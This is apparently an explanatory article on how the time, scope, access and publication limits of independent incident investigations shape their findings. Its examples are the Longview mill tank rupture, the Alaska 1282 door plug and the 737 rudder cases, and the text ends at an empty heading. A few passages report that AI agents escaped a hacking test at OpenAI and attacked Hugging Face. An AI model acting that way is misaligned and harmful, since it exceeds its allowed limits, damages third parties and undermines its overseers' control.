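# Scope and Time Limits of Independent Incident Investigations in Safety-Critical Industries

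## What an independent investigation is and who carries one out

An independent investigation is an inquiry into an incident led by people who do not answer to the organisation that caused it or to that organisation's regulator. They try to explain what happened in enough detail that others can prevent it from happening again. Aviation and the US chemical industry have permanent bodies for this work. In nuclear power, regulators usually do it, and occasionally a special commission does. Medical device makers mostly investigate their own products, and AI companies have only begun to give outsiders access.

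Investigators' time and legal powers vary widely. After an airliner crash, investigators normally get about a year, and the law lets them enter the site, take the wreckage and compel people to testify. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers had no legal powers, and OpenAI decided what to show them, though by their account it was forthcoming.

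### How it differs from other inquiries

Several kinds of inquiry can follow the same accident, and people often confuse them. Nearly every kind has followed the accident on 26 May 2026 at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington, where a tank of white liquor, a caustic solution used in pulping wood, ruptured and killed 11 workers.

One of them came before the rupture. An audit or inspection compares a plant with a standard when there is no accident to explain. In July 2025, ten months before the rupture, a contractor measured the tank's steel shell, found large parts of it thinner than the calculated safe minimum, and reported that the tank was "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it. These details come from an August update by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), published in PaperAge as *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at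 Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026). An inspector of steel plate has no reason to ask why the mill kept the tank in service anyway.

In an enforcement case, a regulator decides whether a company broke the rules and what it should pay. FOX 13 Seattle's *Longview, WA paper mill slapped with record $10M fine in fatal spill* reports that Washington's Department of Labor & Industries interviewed more than 70 witnesses, reviewed more than 40,000 documents and in November 2026 cited the company for 75 violations, with nearly $9.2 million in penalties. The company, which has an obvious interest in the matter, replied that the citations do not establish a root cause, meaning the underlying condition whose correction would prevent this accident and others like it. But the state investigators had gone well beyond checking for violations. They had explained the physical failure (the liquid pressed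 harder than the thinned walls could bear) and had found emails in which company officials discussed repairs and then did nothing.

Enforcement agencies such as OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), however, mostly determine whether a company violated existing regulations, while the CSB can pursue causes that no regulation covers, including fatigue, skipped maintenance or a change of management. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, made this point in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, CSB investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance.

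A criminal inquiry is even narrower, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular person or company committed an offence. Labor & Industries says it will refer the Longview case for possible prosecution. A conviction doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, as an older case from Columbus, Ohio, suggests. An explosion at a resin plant there killed one worker in 2021, and the CSB sent the owner, Yenkin-Majestic, five safety recommendations in 2023. The company pleaded guilty to federal charges on 1 September 2026. It still had not given the CSB a substantive answer on any of the recommendations, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*.

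An organisation can also investigate itself, in an internal post-mortem. Its staff know the system best and can start at once, but they work for the people whose decisions are in question. Nippon Dynawave expects its own root-cause analysis in late spring or early summer of 2027. OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that only OpenAI's document covered the whole story, from before the attack to the days after. METR's team did not see that document before publication and had no mandate to check it. For the parts of the incident that only OpenAI described, the two documents therefore contain no independent account.

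The independent investigation at Longview is the one the CSB opened within a day of the rupture. The board can recommend changes to anyone, including regulators, but it issues no citations. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) describes this role as unique among the bodies that deal with workplace safety. Independence from the regulator matters as much as independence from the company. A regulator that investigates an accident at a plant it inspects is partly investigating itself. Any agency would find it hard to write that its own inspectors should have caught the problem.

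### Time, scope, access and information-sharing

Whoever leads it, an investigation follows terms of reference, the written rules that define what the investigators may do. Four of these rules affect the result most.

Time is how long the investigators have. Washington State, for example, required Labor & Industries to issue its Longview findings within 180 days. Scope is the set of questions, dates, organisations and systems they may examine. OpenAI limited METR's team to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. Access is the evidence, people and equipment (in AI, also the models) that they can actually obtain and test. At Longview, crews have been taking the tank apart since August so that investigators can examine and preserve its pieces. Information-sharing is what investigators may pass on or publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a high-level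 account of the terms themselves.

These terms affect one another. The state's 180 days at Longview ran out on 22 November, while the company expected the dismantling of the tank to last into December and the laboratory work to continue through 2027, according to KLOG's *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Investigation Update*. Labor & Industries therefore had to reach its conclusions before all the physical evidence was available. It had plenty of documents and witnesses, which may well be enough to decide whether managers ignored a warning but are not enough for metallurgy. The CSB has no such deadline. Its investigation would probably not end before spring and could take up to two years, KLOG reported.

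### Who investigates in each sector

Aviation investigations follow an international framework. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it and gives the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft a right to take part. It names prevention as the sole objective and requires investigations to be separate from any proceeding to assign blame. Most countries with a large aviation industry have a permanent body that investigates accidents. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which says Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events in rail, road, marine, pipeline and commercial space transport.

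Nuclear power has no equivalent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends teams of its own staff to serious events, but it also licenses and inspects the plants, so these teams don't meet the definition of an independent investigation given above. After the worst accidents, governments have turned to one-off commissions. President Carter appointed one after Three Mile Island in 1979, and Japan's parliament set up another after Fukushima in 2011.

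In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which Congress modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates chemical accidents. With medical devices, by contrast, the manufacturer receives the complaint, examines the device if it can get it back, and reports to a regulator, which reviews the reports and can carry out an inspection.

For AI, outside evaluators work by agreement with the company, as METR did. Much of the public record of AI failures comes from journalism instead. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled on aviation's accident databases. It concluded that such collections lack the investigators who make the aviation records useful. The database's editors had begun asking developers and the organisations using the systems for their own accounts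 of what went wrong, but had received one for only 5.8% of new incidents. The paper's review included an exception, the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. A researcher could identify 24 separate sources of risk from reports on that death because it was a transport accident and official investigators had already examined it.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes filling the gap with a law that would require companies to notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the AI system and require safety changes across the industry. Ortega borrows from both the NTSB and the NRC, but this last power is closer to the NRC model because the same agency would find the cause and require the fixes. In American aviation, the NTSB can only recommend changes to the Federal Aviation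 Administration (FAA), which makes the rules.

| Sector and investigator | Legal basis | Powers | Usual duration | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: national bodies such as the NTSB | Annex 13; in the US, the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 | Site entry, subpoenas, testing of wreckage | Target of 12 months; major cases often take longer | Final report is public |
| Nuclear: regulator's teams, one-off commissions | In the US, the Atomic Energy Act; a special law or order for each commission | Regulator's inspection powers; a commission has what its founders grant | About six months for the Three Mile Island and Fukushima commissions | Normally public, minus security-sensitive details |
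| Chemicals (US): CSB | Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 | Site entry, subpoenas; no fines or orders | 6 to 18 months, sometimes longer | Must report causes to the public; trade secrets protected |
| Medical devices: manufacturer, with regulator reviewing | In the US, Part 803 of the federal device rules; in the EU, the Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer holds the records; regulator can inspect | First report due within 30 days (US) or 15 days (EU) at most; no fixed end to the analysis | US regulator publishes event reports; the full analysis usually stays private |
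| AI: outside evaluators | Agreement with the company | Whatever the company grants | Six days on site in the 2026 OpenAI review | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The CSB's figure of 6 to 18 months comes from Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*.

### The NTSB and the CSB in late 2026

The legal footing of both American boards has weakened since 2025.

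The president nominates the five members of the NTSB, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Under the 1974 Act a president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a clause meant to let the board criticise a government agency without fear. On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no grounds. In March 2026 it dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, and publicly made allegations against him, but he denied them and called the firing a "political hit job" (Fortune, 2026).

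Brown sued. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). On 31 October the trial judge applied that ruling to the NTSB, holding that Congress cannot protect its members from removal because they exercise executive power. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Brown v. Trump* does not record whether Brown has appealed. Michael Graham, who had become vice chairman, retired on 2 October, as the NTSB (2026) had announced in August. In early December the board listed three members.

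Career staff still collect the facts, but the members vote on the probable cause of each major accident, and the president can now remove them as freely as the officials they may have to criticise. In some crashes the government is one of the parties under investigation, because the FAA runs the country's air traffic control. The dismissals are not evidence that anyone has distorted a finding.

The CSB faces a threat to its budget. It also has five seats with five-year terms, and the Clean Air Act requires members to have knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Only two of the seats were filled at the end of May 2026. The board has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million a year, and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations.

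In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to close the CSB, the sixth such request since 2017 according to the trade magazine Safety+Health. A spokesperson for the White House budget office told Sherwood that the CSB is an unconstitutional independent agency and that it duplicates the EPA and OSHA. The constitutional claim looks stronger after the Supreme Court's June ruling, although that ruling concerns who may fire an agency's leaders and does not require abolishing the agency. The duplication claim is weaker. Marty Cohen, an environmental health specialist at the University of Washington, answered it in KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), saying that regulators look for violations, but preventing the next accident may require knowing more than which rules a company broke. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical companies'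 trade association, has lobbied to keep the board, which it would be unlikely to do if the board merely repeated the regulators' enforcement work.

Congress has refused every earlier request. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the board received $14 million for fiscal 2026, in a spending package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. For fiscal 2027, a House subcommittee proposed about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 40%. Catherine Sandoval, a former board member, warned in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* that this would not pay for the existing staff. In June, days after the Longview deaths, a House committee restored the figure to $14 million, but both chambers still had to approve it and the president had to sign it. National Law Review's *Continuing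 Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* describes a stopgap law of 2 September that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026 at the latest. The CSB is likely to finish its Longview investigation months after that date.

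## What it means to find a root cause

Investigators distinguish between proximate causes, root causes and contributing factors. The proximate cause is the last failure or act that directly produced the harm. A root cause is an underlying condition whose correction would prevent a repeat, and it may lie in design, organisation or oversight. A contributing factor made the accident more likely or more severe, although the accident might have happened without it. To tell a root cause from a contributing factor, investigators therefore have to ask whether the accident would have happened without it. They can seldom test the answer, so two competent teams may classify the same facts differently.

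The NTSB's "probable cause", the statement its members vote on, doesn't match any of these terms exactly. A single statement can cite a physical failure, a company's management and, as a contributor, the regulator.

The loss of a door plug from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 illustrates all of these terms. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. On 5 January 2024, a nearly new Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a plug 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of the left side of the cabin. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty. The NTSB published its findings seventeen months later in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

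### From the missing bolts to the regulator

Twelve stops along the edges of the plug press against pads on the aircraft's frame and keep the plug from moving outward. The plug has to slide upward to get past the pads, and four bolts prevent that. Searchers found the plug on the ground but none of the bolts. This didn't prove that the bolts had been missing before the flight, because they could have broken during the blowout.

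The NTSB's metallurgists determined from the bolt holes that the bolts were missing when the plug tore loose. Bolts would have gouged or deformed the surrounding metal, and the metallurgists found no such damage. Faint rings left by washers showed that someone had once installed the hardware. Lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near the seal showed that the plug had crept upward during earlier flights.

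Investigators then removed the bolts from the undamaged plug on the right side of the same aircraft. The plug stayed in place, and two people had to pull with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds to lift it. That helped explain how the aircraft had made about 150 flights without the bolts, but not why the left plug had moved at all. Boeing engineers used recorded flight data to model the forces on the plug and found moments when the 63-pound panel effectively weighed only about 25 pounds. The NTSB judged it likely that vibration and flexing in normal flight had gradually worked the plug upward.

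The evidence that the bolts were missing was mostly physical, but investigators needed records and interviews to find out why.

On 1 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace them, and Boeing had to take out all four bolts and open the plug to let Spirit's mechanics in. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this work, which is an entry in the production system that lists the steps for putting the parts back and requires the necessary inspections. Investigators found no sign that anyone had created one.

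The NTSB worked out the timing from messages, timecards, entry logs and photographs. Someone had opened the plug by mid-morning on 18 September, and someone closed it on the evening of the 19th, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that one employee texted to another at about 6:39 that evening shows the plug shut and three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth out of view. Without a removal record, nothing prompted an inspection. The inspector who signed off the rivet job the next day checked that the paperwork was complete but did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug.

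Nobody has established who opened or closed the plug. The NTSB interviewed 17 people from the production line and took statements from many more, and none said they knew. Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators believe someone probably threw the bolts away. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that the crew that moves aircraft out of the factory had closed the plug, and Boeing lost access to the NTSB's information because of this disclosure. At a public hearing in August, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

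Because the NTSB couldn't identify the worker who opened the plug, it couldn't determine whether that person had enough training to understand why the record mattered. This affects the choice of remedy as well as the question of blame. A worker who had never heard of the rule would need training, and one who misread it would need a clearer rule. If the worker knew the rule and skipped it to save time, the schedule may be the problem.

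The NTSB looked instead at the conditions anyone on that line would have worked under. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than directions about when a record was necessary. One man with about 25 years' experience usually opened door plugs, and he was on leave on both days. Investigators interviewed four other members of the door team. Each had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing trained them on the job, without a list of tasks to master or a record of what each had practised.

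The link between these conditions and the missing record is an inference, and the NTSB worded it as one, concluding that the conditions made such an error more likely. A search of Boeing's files could find only documented door plug openings and removals. It found 62 since 2018, all with removal records, which seems to weaken the inference but doesn't rule out openings that nobody documented. Problems with the same instruction had also come up in 16 regulatory cases between 2018 and 2023 and in internal audits of several production lines, which makes the NTSB's inference considerably stronger.

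Investigators also wanted to know whether pressure to keep the production line moving had played a part. They prepared a survey of Boeing's workforce for 1 October 2024, but a strike began about two weeks earlier and lasted seven weeks. In December the NTSB decided that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It dropped the survey and made no finding on Boeing's safety culture.

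The investigation reached as high as the FAA, which oversees Boeing's production. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None mentioned the removal instruction, although the agency's own enforcement files referred to it repeatedly. The FAA's system for planning audits did not reliably alert inspectors to such patterns, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News. They were harder to see before the accident, when the removal instruction was one problem among dozens.

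In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the loss of the plug to Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. It hardly mentioned the unknown worker. Dekker (2017) calls this approach the new view of human error, in which a mistake is a symptom of deeper trouble and the point where an investigation should start. Board member Michael Graham went further in a separate statement, doubting that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal and put the bolts back.

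### Why the search has no natural end

The NTSB could have gone on to ask why the FAA had assigned only five inspectors to the 737 line, and who had set the agency's budget. It could also have asked why Boeing had lost so many experienced workers. Boeing had cut production after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and again in the pandemic, and many of these workers left. In that sense, the earlier crashes are among the causes of this accident.

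Rasmussen writes in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident depends on a "stop-rule", a practical reason for ending the analysis at a particular point. Investigators may stop because they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of explanation, or find something that somebody can fix. In the investigation of flight 1282, the information ran out at the unknown worker. Further up the causal chain, the NTSB stopped at two organisations to which it could send recommendations.

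The causes an investigation finds depend on its method as well as on where it stops. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and their underlying assumptions about accidents. The manuals generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information, and treated accidents as the result of several factors in a linear chain of cause and effect. They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions. Because they studied manuals rather than finished investigations, their evidence is stronger on what investigators set out to look for than on what investigators miss.

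When Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned a survey of other investigation methods, the industry had been using the same method since the 1990s. The regulator wanted to know how well that method found root causes compared with the others (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008, *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*). An accident doesn't necessarily lead people to correct a poor method. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people often explain a major accident in a way that fits what they already believed.

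The NTSB began the door-plug investigation with five teams, covering flight operations, structures, materials, aircraft systems and cabin safety. It then added a sixth, on manufacturing and human performance, and sent it to the Seattle area. Without that team, the NTSB might have explained the missing bolts well but reported little about the factory.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she criticises explaining accidents as chains of events, because the choice of which events to include and which conditions connect them is subjective. Systemic factors tend to be left out because they aren't events. On this view, a single "root cause" is mostly the point where somebody stopped adding to the chain. The decline in experience at Renton, for example, took years and affected the training, the opening of the plug and its closing,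 so it has no single position between the rivets and the blowout. Homendy made a related point at the NTSB's final meeting, saying that such an accident "only happens when there are multiple system failures", according to OPB (2025).

Even so, investigators have to stop somewhere, because an inquiry that followed every condition would never produce a recommendation. Some decisions can't wait for even a modest analysis. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection the day after the accident, long before anyone understood the paperwork. Investigators can reasonably stop when they reach conditions that an identifiable organisation can change and that, if changed, would prevent a whole class of accidents. They should explain why they stopped there. Leveson's objection convincingly counters the idea that an accident has only one root cause, but it doesn't make the search for root causes pointless.

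### Four signs that investigators found a cause

If the stopping point is partly a choice, readers need a way to tell a real cause from a plausible story. Four signs help, although none is conclusive.

**The cause can be reproduced in a test.** Testing works best for physical failures. Even for flight 1282, the test was incomplete because the right-hand plug stayed in place without its bolts, and investigators needed a computer model to explain the gradual movement. Organizational causes can't be tested this way, because nobody can repeat the September 2023 work at Renton with a shorter instruction and a better-trained door team.

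**The finding survives a later inquiry.** The first official account of Chernobyl, which blamed the operators, did not survive later inquiry. The NTSB's criticism of the FAA has fared better so far. In October 2024, while the NTSB was still investigating, the Department of Transportation's inspector general published an audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The auditors, who had started in 2022, before the accident, found similar weaknesses in how the FAA planned audits and identified repeated problems. But the two inquiries were not entirely separate, because the auditors had read an earlier NTSB report on Boeing's production, and the NTSB published its evidence on the FAA just as they were finishing.

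**The same type of accident does not recur after the fix.** A repeat can show that an earlier investigation missed the cause, as in the 737 rudder cases of the 1990s. When the accident is rare, the absence of a repeat is much weaker evidence that investigators found the cause. Inspectors found the bolts in place on every other 737-9 they checked after the grounding, so a second blowout was unlikely even if Boeing changed nothing.

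Counting the smaller failures that come before an accident is more useful than counting accidents. Boeing revised its removal instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023 and sent employees 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023, yet workers continued to remove parts without the right records, so those fixes had not removed the cause. The company revised the instruction again in June 2024 and allowed only people who had completed new training to create removal records. Checking whether undocumented removals have stopped since then would test the NTSB's explanation better than checking whether another door plug has blown out.

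**The recommendations reach design or organisation.** An investigation that ends by telling workers to take more care has probably stopped too early. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations, 11 to the FAA and 8 to Boeing, and several called for changes to training, audits and record-keeping. It also asked Boeing to finish redesigning the plug. Two extra devices would hold the plug down even without its bolts, and workers could not install the wall panels until they had engaged those devices. The redesign would work whether the unknown worker was untrained, confused or in a hurry, so it does not depend on filling the largest gap in the evidence. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the redesigned plug to new aircraft in 2026.

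By themselves, ambitious recommendations are weak evidence that an investigation found a root cause, because investigators can recommend a reorganisation without having shown that the organisation helped cause the incident. Investigators also do not always base their remedies on the causes they find. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) describes other influences on their choice, including cognitive and political biases.

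### Why pairs of investigations are better evidence

Comparing the number of root causes found by long and short investigations would reveal little about whether more time helps, because more serious accidents get more time and money. Flight 1282 killed nobody, but it could easily have been a disaster and it involved a major manufacturer. Its investigation received 17 months, six specialist teams and a two-day public hearing, far more than that of a typical light-aircraft crash. If long investigations find more organisational causes, one reason may be that airliner accidents involve larger organisations, with more files to read. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the hardest cases often take longest and some end without an answer, which makes long investigations look less effective than they are.

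Paired investigations, meaning two or more inquiries into the same event or fault under different terms, avoid much of this problem. Because the accident and the company are the same, any difference in the findings is more likely to come from each team's time, scope, access or publication rules.

Two inquiries into Boeing's safety culture are hard to compare because they focused on different parts of the company. The NTSB reached no conclusion about safety culture after losing its survey to the strike. A panel of experts set up under a 2020 law had already reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw safety culture differently, and that some interviewees doubted whether the company's reporting systems protected them from retaliation. The panel started earlier, but that may not explain why it reached findings and the NTSB did not, because the panel had concentrated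 on the Boeing unit that does certification work on the FAA's behalf, not on the Renton production line.

Even a close pair of investigations is not a controlled experiment, because the later team usually knows what the earlier one found and where it got stuck. The later team may also have more time, stronger powers and better technology, which makes it hard to credit any one of them for a different finding. Governments seldom reopen an inquiry that satisfied everybody, so first investigations that went wrong are overrepresented in the available pairs. The later team can also be mistaken. Pairs are most informative when the second finding depends on a particular document, witness or test that the first team could not obtain, or on a question it was not allowed to ask.

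## How long investigations take and what deadlines do

The report deadline is the most visible limit on an investigation's time, but there are three others: evidence disappears, the legal period for penalties runs out, and equipment with the same fault may stay in use elsewhere. A later deadline gives investigators longer to work, but it cannot bring back lost evidence and may leave the public exposed to the fault for longer.

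Some evidence lasts only hours. The cockpit voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 kept only the last two hours of sound, and because nobody cut its power in time after the landing, it recorded over the blowout. In 2024 Congress voted to require recorders that hold 25 hours. Boeing's factory video from the days of the door-plug work was gone before the accident. Evidence like this survives only if somebody acts early to keep it. Under the NRC's (2023) incident investigation rules, a regional administrator can send a nuclear plant's owner a letter covering failed equipment, quarantined areas and the preservation of data.

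Legal deadlines for enforcement are usually short. OSHA must issue a citation within six months of a violation, so, like Washington State at Longview, it may have to reach its conclusions before a safety board does.

For the public, the most important period is how long the hazard stays in service. The NRC has some control over this, because the owner of a plant that has shut down needs its agreement to restart if the event was serious enough for one of its incident investigation teams. Investigators can then take their time without exposing anyone to the same fault at that plant, although similar plants may still be running. Airliners seldom stop flying during an investigation. Airlines were using more than 3,000 Boeing 737s in 1999, when the NTSB finished its long inquiry into the plane's rudder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*.

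### The main deadlines and how often investigators meet them

Under Annex 13, the preliminary report on an aviation accident is due within 30 days and gives the established facts. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says this report is valuable because it makes clear what investigators know, what they are still examining and what they have ruled out. The final report is due "as soon as possible and, if possible, within twelve months", as quoted in *Improving the Timeliness of Final Accident Reports*, a paper by IATA, the Flight Safety Foundation (FSF) and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA). If the investigation takes longer, the country in charge must publish an update on each anniversary of the accident, the Oman Observer reports.

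Hospitals have much less time. The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits American health care organisations. After a death or severe harm that did not result mainly from the patient's illness, its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) gives them 45 business days, or nine weeks, to work out why it happened and write a plan to prevent a repeat. England's National Health Service used to allow 60 working days, but its 2022 framework dropped that limit. The hospital now agrees a timetable with the patient or family and should normally finish within six months.

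| Investigation | When the report is due | If investigators need longer |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation accident, under Annex 13 | Preliminary report in 30 days; final report in 12 months if possible | Update on each anniversary |
| Serious event at a US nuclear plant, by an NRC incident investigation team | About 45 days after the team starts work | NRC managers can allow more time |
| Severe harm in an accredited US hospital | Analysis and action plan in 45 business days | After another 45 days, the hospital risks its accreditation status |
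| Serious incident in the English health service, under the rules before 2022 | 60 working days | No fixed limit under the new framework |
| US chemical accident, by the CSB | No deadline | Not applicable |

These deadlines require very different things. An aviation report is a public document by an outside body, while a hospital's analysis is internal, and the hospital doesn't have to report the event to the Joint Commission. The deadlines for medical device makers and AI companies mostly concern telling a regulator that an incident has happened, which takes far less work than explaining it.

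Countries often miss the 12-month target for aviation. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* reviewed 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 and found final reports for 63%. That figure counts reports completed at any time, so the share completed within a year must be lower. IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* calls the 63% rate far from satisfactory. Most of the investigations have had enough time to finish.

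Other counts show lower completion rates. In September 2025, FlightGlobal reported IATA's calculation that 43% of commercial accidents and incidents between 2018 and 2023 still had no final report. IFATCA's *Publication of Final Reports*, a joint paper from the air traffic controllers' federation and other bodies, also gives a Flight Safety Foundation count that includes unscheduled flights and serious incidents. In that count, investigators had completed reports on only 160 of 448 events (36%) between 2018 and 2022.

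These figures don't separate difficult investigations from neglected ones. A country may miss the target because a fault is hard to reproduce, the country has too few investigators, or its government dislikes the findings. IFATCA complains that many anniversary updates add little to the preliminary report, so they may not help readers tell which reason applies.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

The NTSB's investigations of two 737 crashes in the 1990s are the strongest pair for judging the value of time. The NTSB failed to explain the first crash, found a probable explanation while investigating the second, and then revised its first report.

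On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was lining up to land at Colorado Springs in gusty wind. About 1,000 feet above the ground, it turned sharply to the right, rolled over and dived into a park. All 25 people on board died. The plane hit the ground about nine seconds after the upset began.

The investigators considered two main possible causes. One was a malfunction of the rudder, the movable panel on the tail that swings the aircraft's nose left or right. In the week before the crash, two crews had reported that the aircraft yawed right without a command, and mechanics had replaced parts that later tested normal. The other was a rotor, a rolling tube of air that strong wind can create behind mountains.

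There was too little evidence to choose between them. The flight data recorder stored only altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and use of the radio, not the position of the rudder or the angle of the wings. Fire and impact had badly damaged the power control unit, the hydraulic device that moves the rudder, so nobody could run it. These details come from the NTSB's revised report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001), which keeps most of the original text.

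The first investigation came close to finding the cause in July 1992, when a United captain checking the controls of another 737 in Chicago felt a rudder pedal jam. Tests on that aircraft's power control unit showed that it could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. The fault was in a valve with two metal slides, one inside the other, which direct hydraulic fluid to move the rudder left or right. If the outer slide travelled too far, the fluid went the wrong way.

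Investigators checked the valve from flight 585 for the same fault, but its dimensions ruled out this kind of reversal. On 8 December 1992, after a 21-month investigation, the NTSB adopted a report that left the cause undetermined. It had already asked the FAA to require a design change for the fault found in Chicago. In January 1994, the FAA ordered airlines to test their valves repeatedly until they fitted new ones.

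On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, rolled and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its flight recorder captured 11 kinds of data, according to the NTSB, which was still few for an airliner in 1994. The valve, however, had survived well enough to test, and it passed the manufacturer's standard checks several times.

In January 1996 the NTSB set up a panel of outside technical experts to review its work on the aircraft's systems. The panel recommended testing how sudden temperature changes affected the power control unit. On 9 June 1996, before the tests began, the pilots of Eastwind Airlines flight 517 temporarily lost control of their 737 near Richmond, Virginia, but recovered and landed. This gave investigators a third case, and the first with an intact aircraft and a crew who could describe what had happened.

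The captain remembered pressing very hard on a rudder pedal. At that speed, a rudder working normally should have moved about 9 degrees before air pressure stopped it. The flight data suggested it had moved only 6 to 6.5 degrees, which fitted a jammed valve pushing the rudder the wrong way with less than its usual force.

In the temperature tests of August and October 1996, investigators cooled the valve from flight 427 to about −40°F and pumped in hydraulic fluid at 170°F. The valve stuck for several seconds, while a new one worked normally under the same conditions. Observers did not see the output reverse. Measurements of the fluid showed that the outer slide had briefly jammed against the valve's housing and that the inner slide had then moved too far.

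Boeing's engineers studied the October data separately. They modified a new unit to hold the outer slide in a jammed position, then applied a full rudder command. The internal linkages bent slightly, which let the inner slide overshoot and sent the rudder the wrong way. In November the NTSB compared three units. In the new unit, the outer slide had to jam at 38% of its travel in one direction before the rudder stalled or reversed, compared with only 12% in the unit from flight 427.

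A pilot who reacted normally to this fault would make it worse. When the nose swings right, the pilot presses the left pedal, and the rudder moves further right. An NTSB employee who tried a simulated jam on a parked 737 found that the pedal pushed back steadily however hard he pressed.

The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999) concluded that a jam of this kind most likely caused the crash. Aviation Week's *Rudder Reversal Cited in USAir and United Accidents* reported that the investigation took four and a half years, the longest in the agency's history. In March 2001, ten years after flight 585 crashed at Colorado Springs, the NTSB gave that crash the same probable cause.

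This explanation was inferred from all three events. Investigators found no marks from a jam in any of the three valves, although the tests had shown that a jam need not leave any. The laboratory conditions were also far harsher than those in flight. When Boeing measured temperatures on a 737 in flight, the valve housing and the fluid entering the unit were within about 15°F of each other. In the laboratory, the smallest difference that jammed even an unusually tight valve was 145°F. The NTSB suggested that small particles in the fluid might make a jam possible at smaller differences, but it did not reproduce a jam in normal conditions.

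In its submission on flight 427, Boeing argued that investigators should name a probable cause only on "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. Boeing also proposed a new rotor model for flight 585. The rotor would have needed to follow the aircraft to the ground while strengthening to 1.8 radians per second, about 36 times the strongest that scientists had documented in the area. It should also have disturbed the recorded altitude and airspeed, but the NTSB found no sign of that. The rudder explanation is much more convincing, although the NTSB was right to qualify it with "most likely".

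### How much of the difference was time

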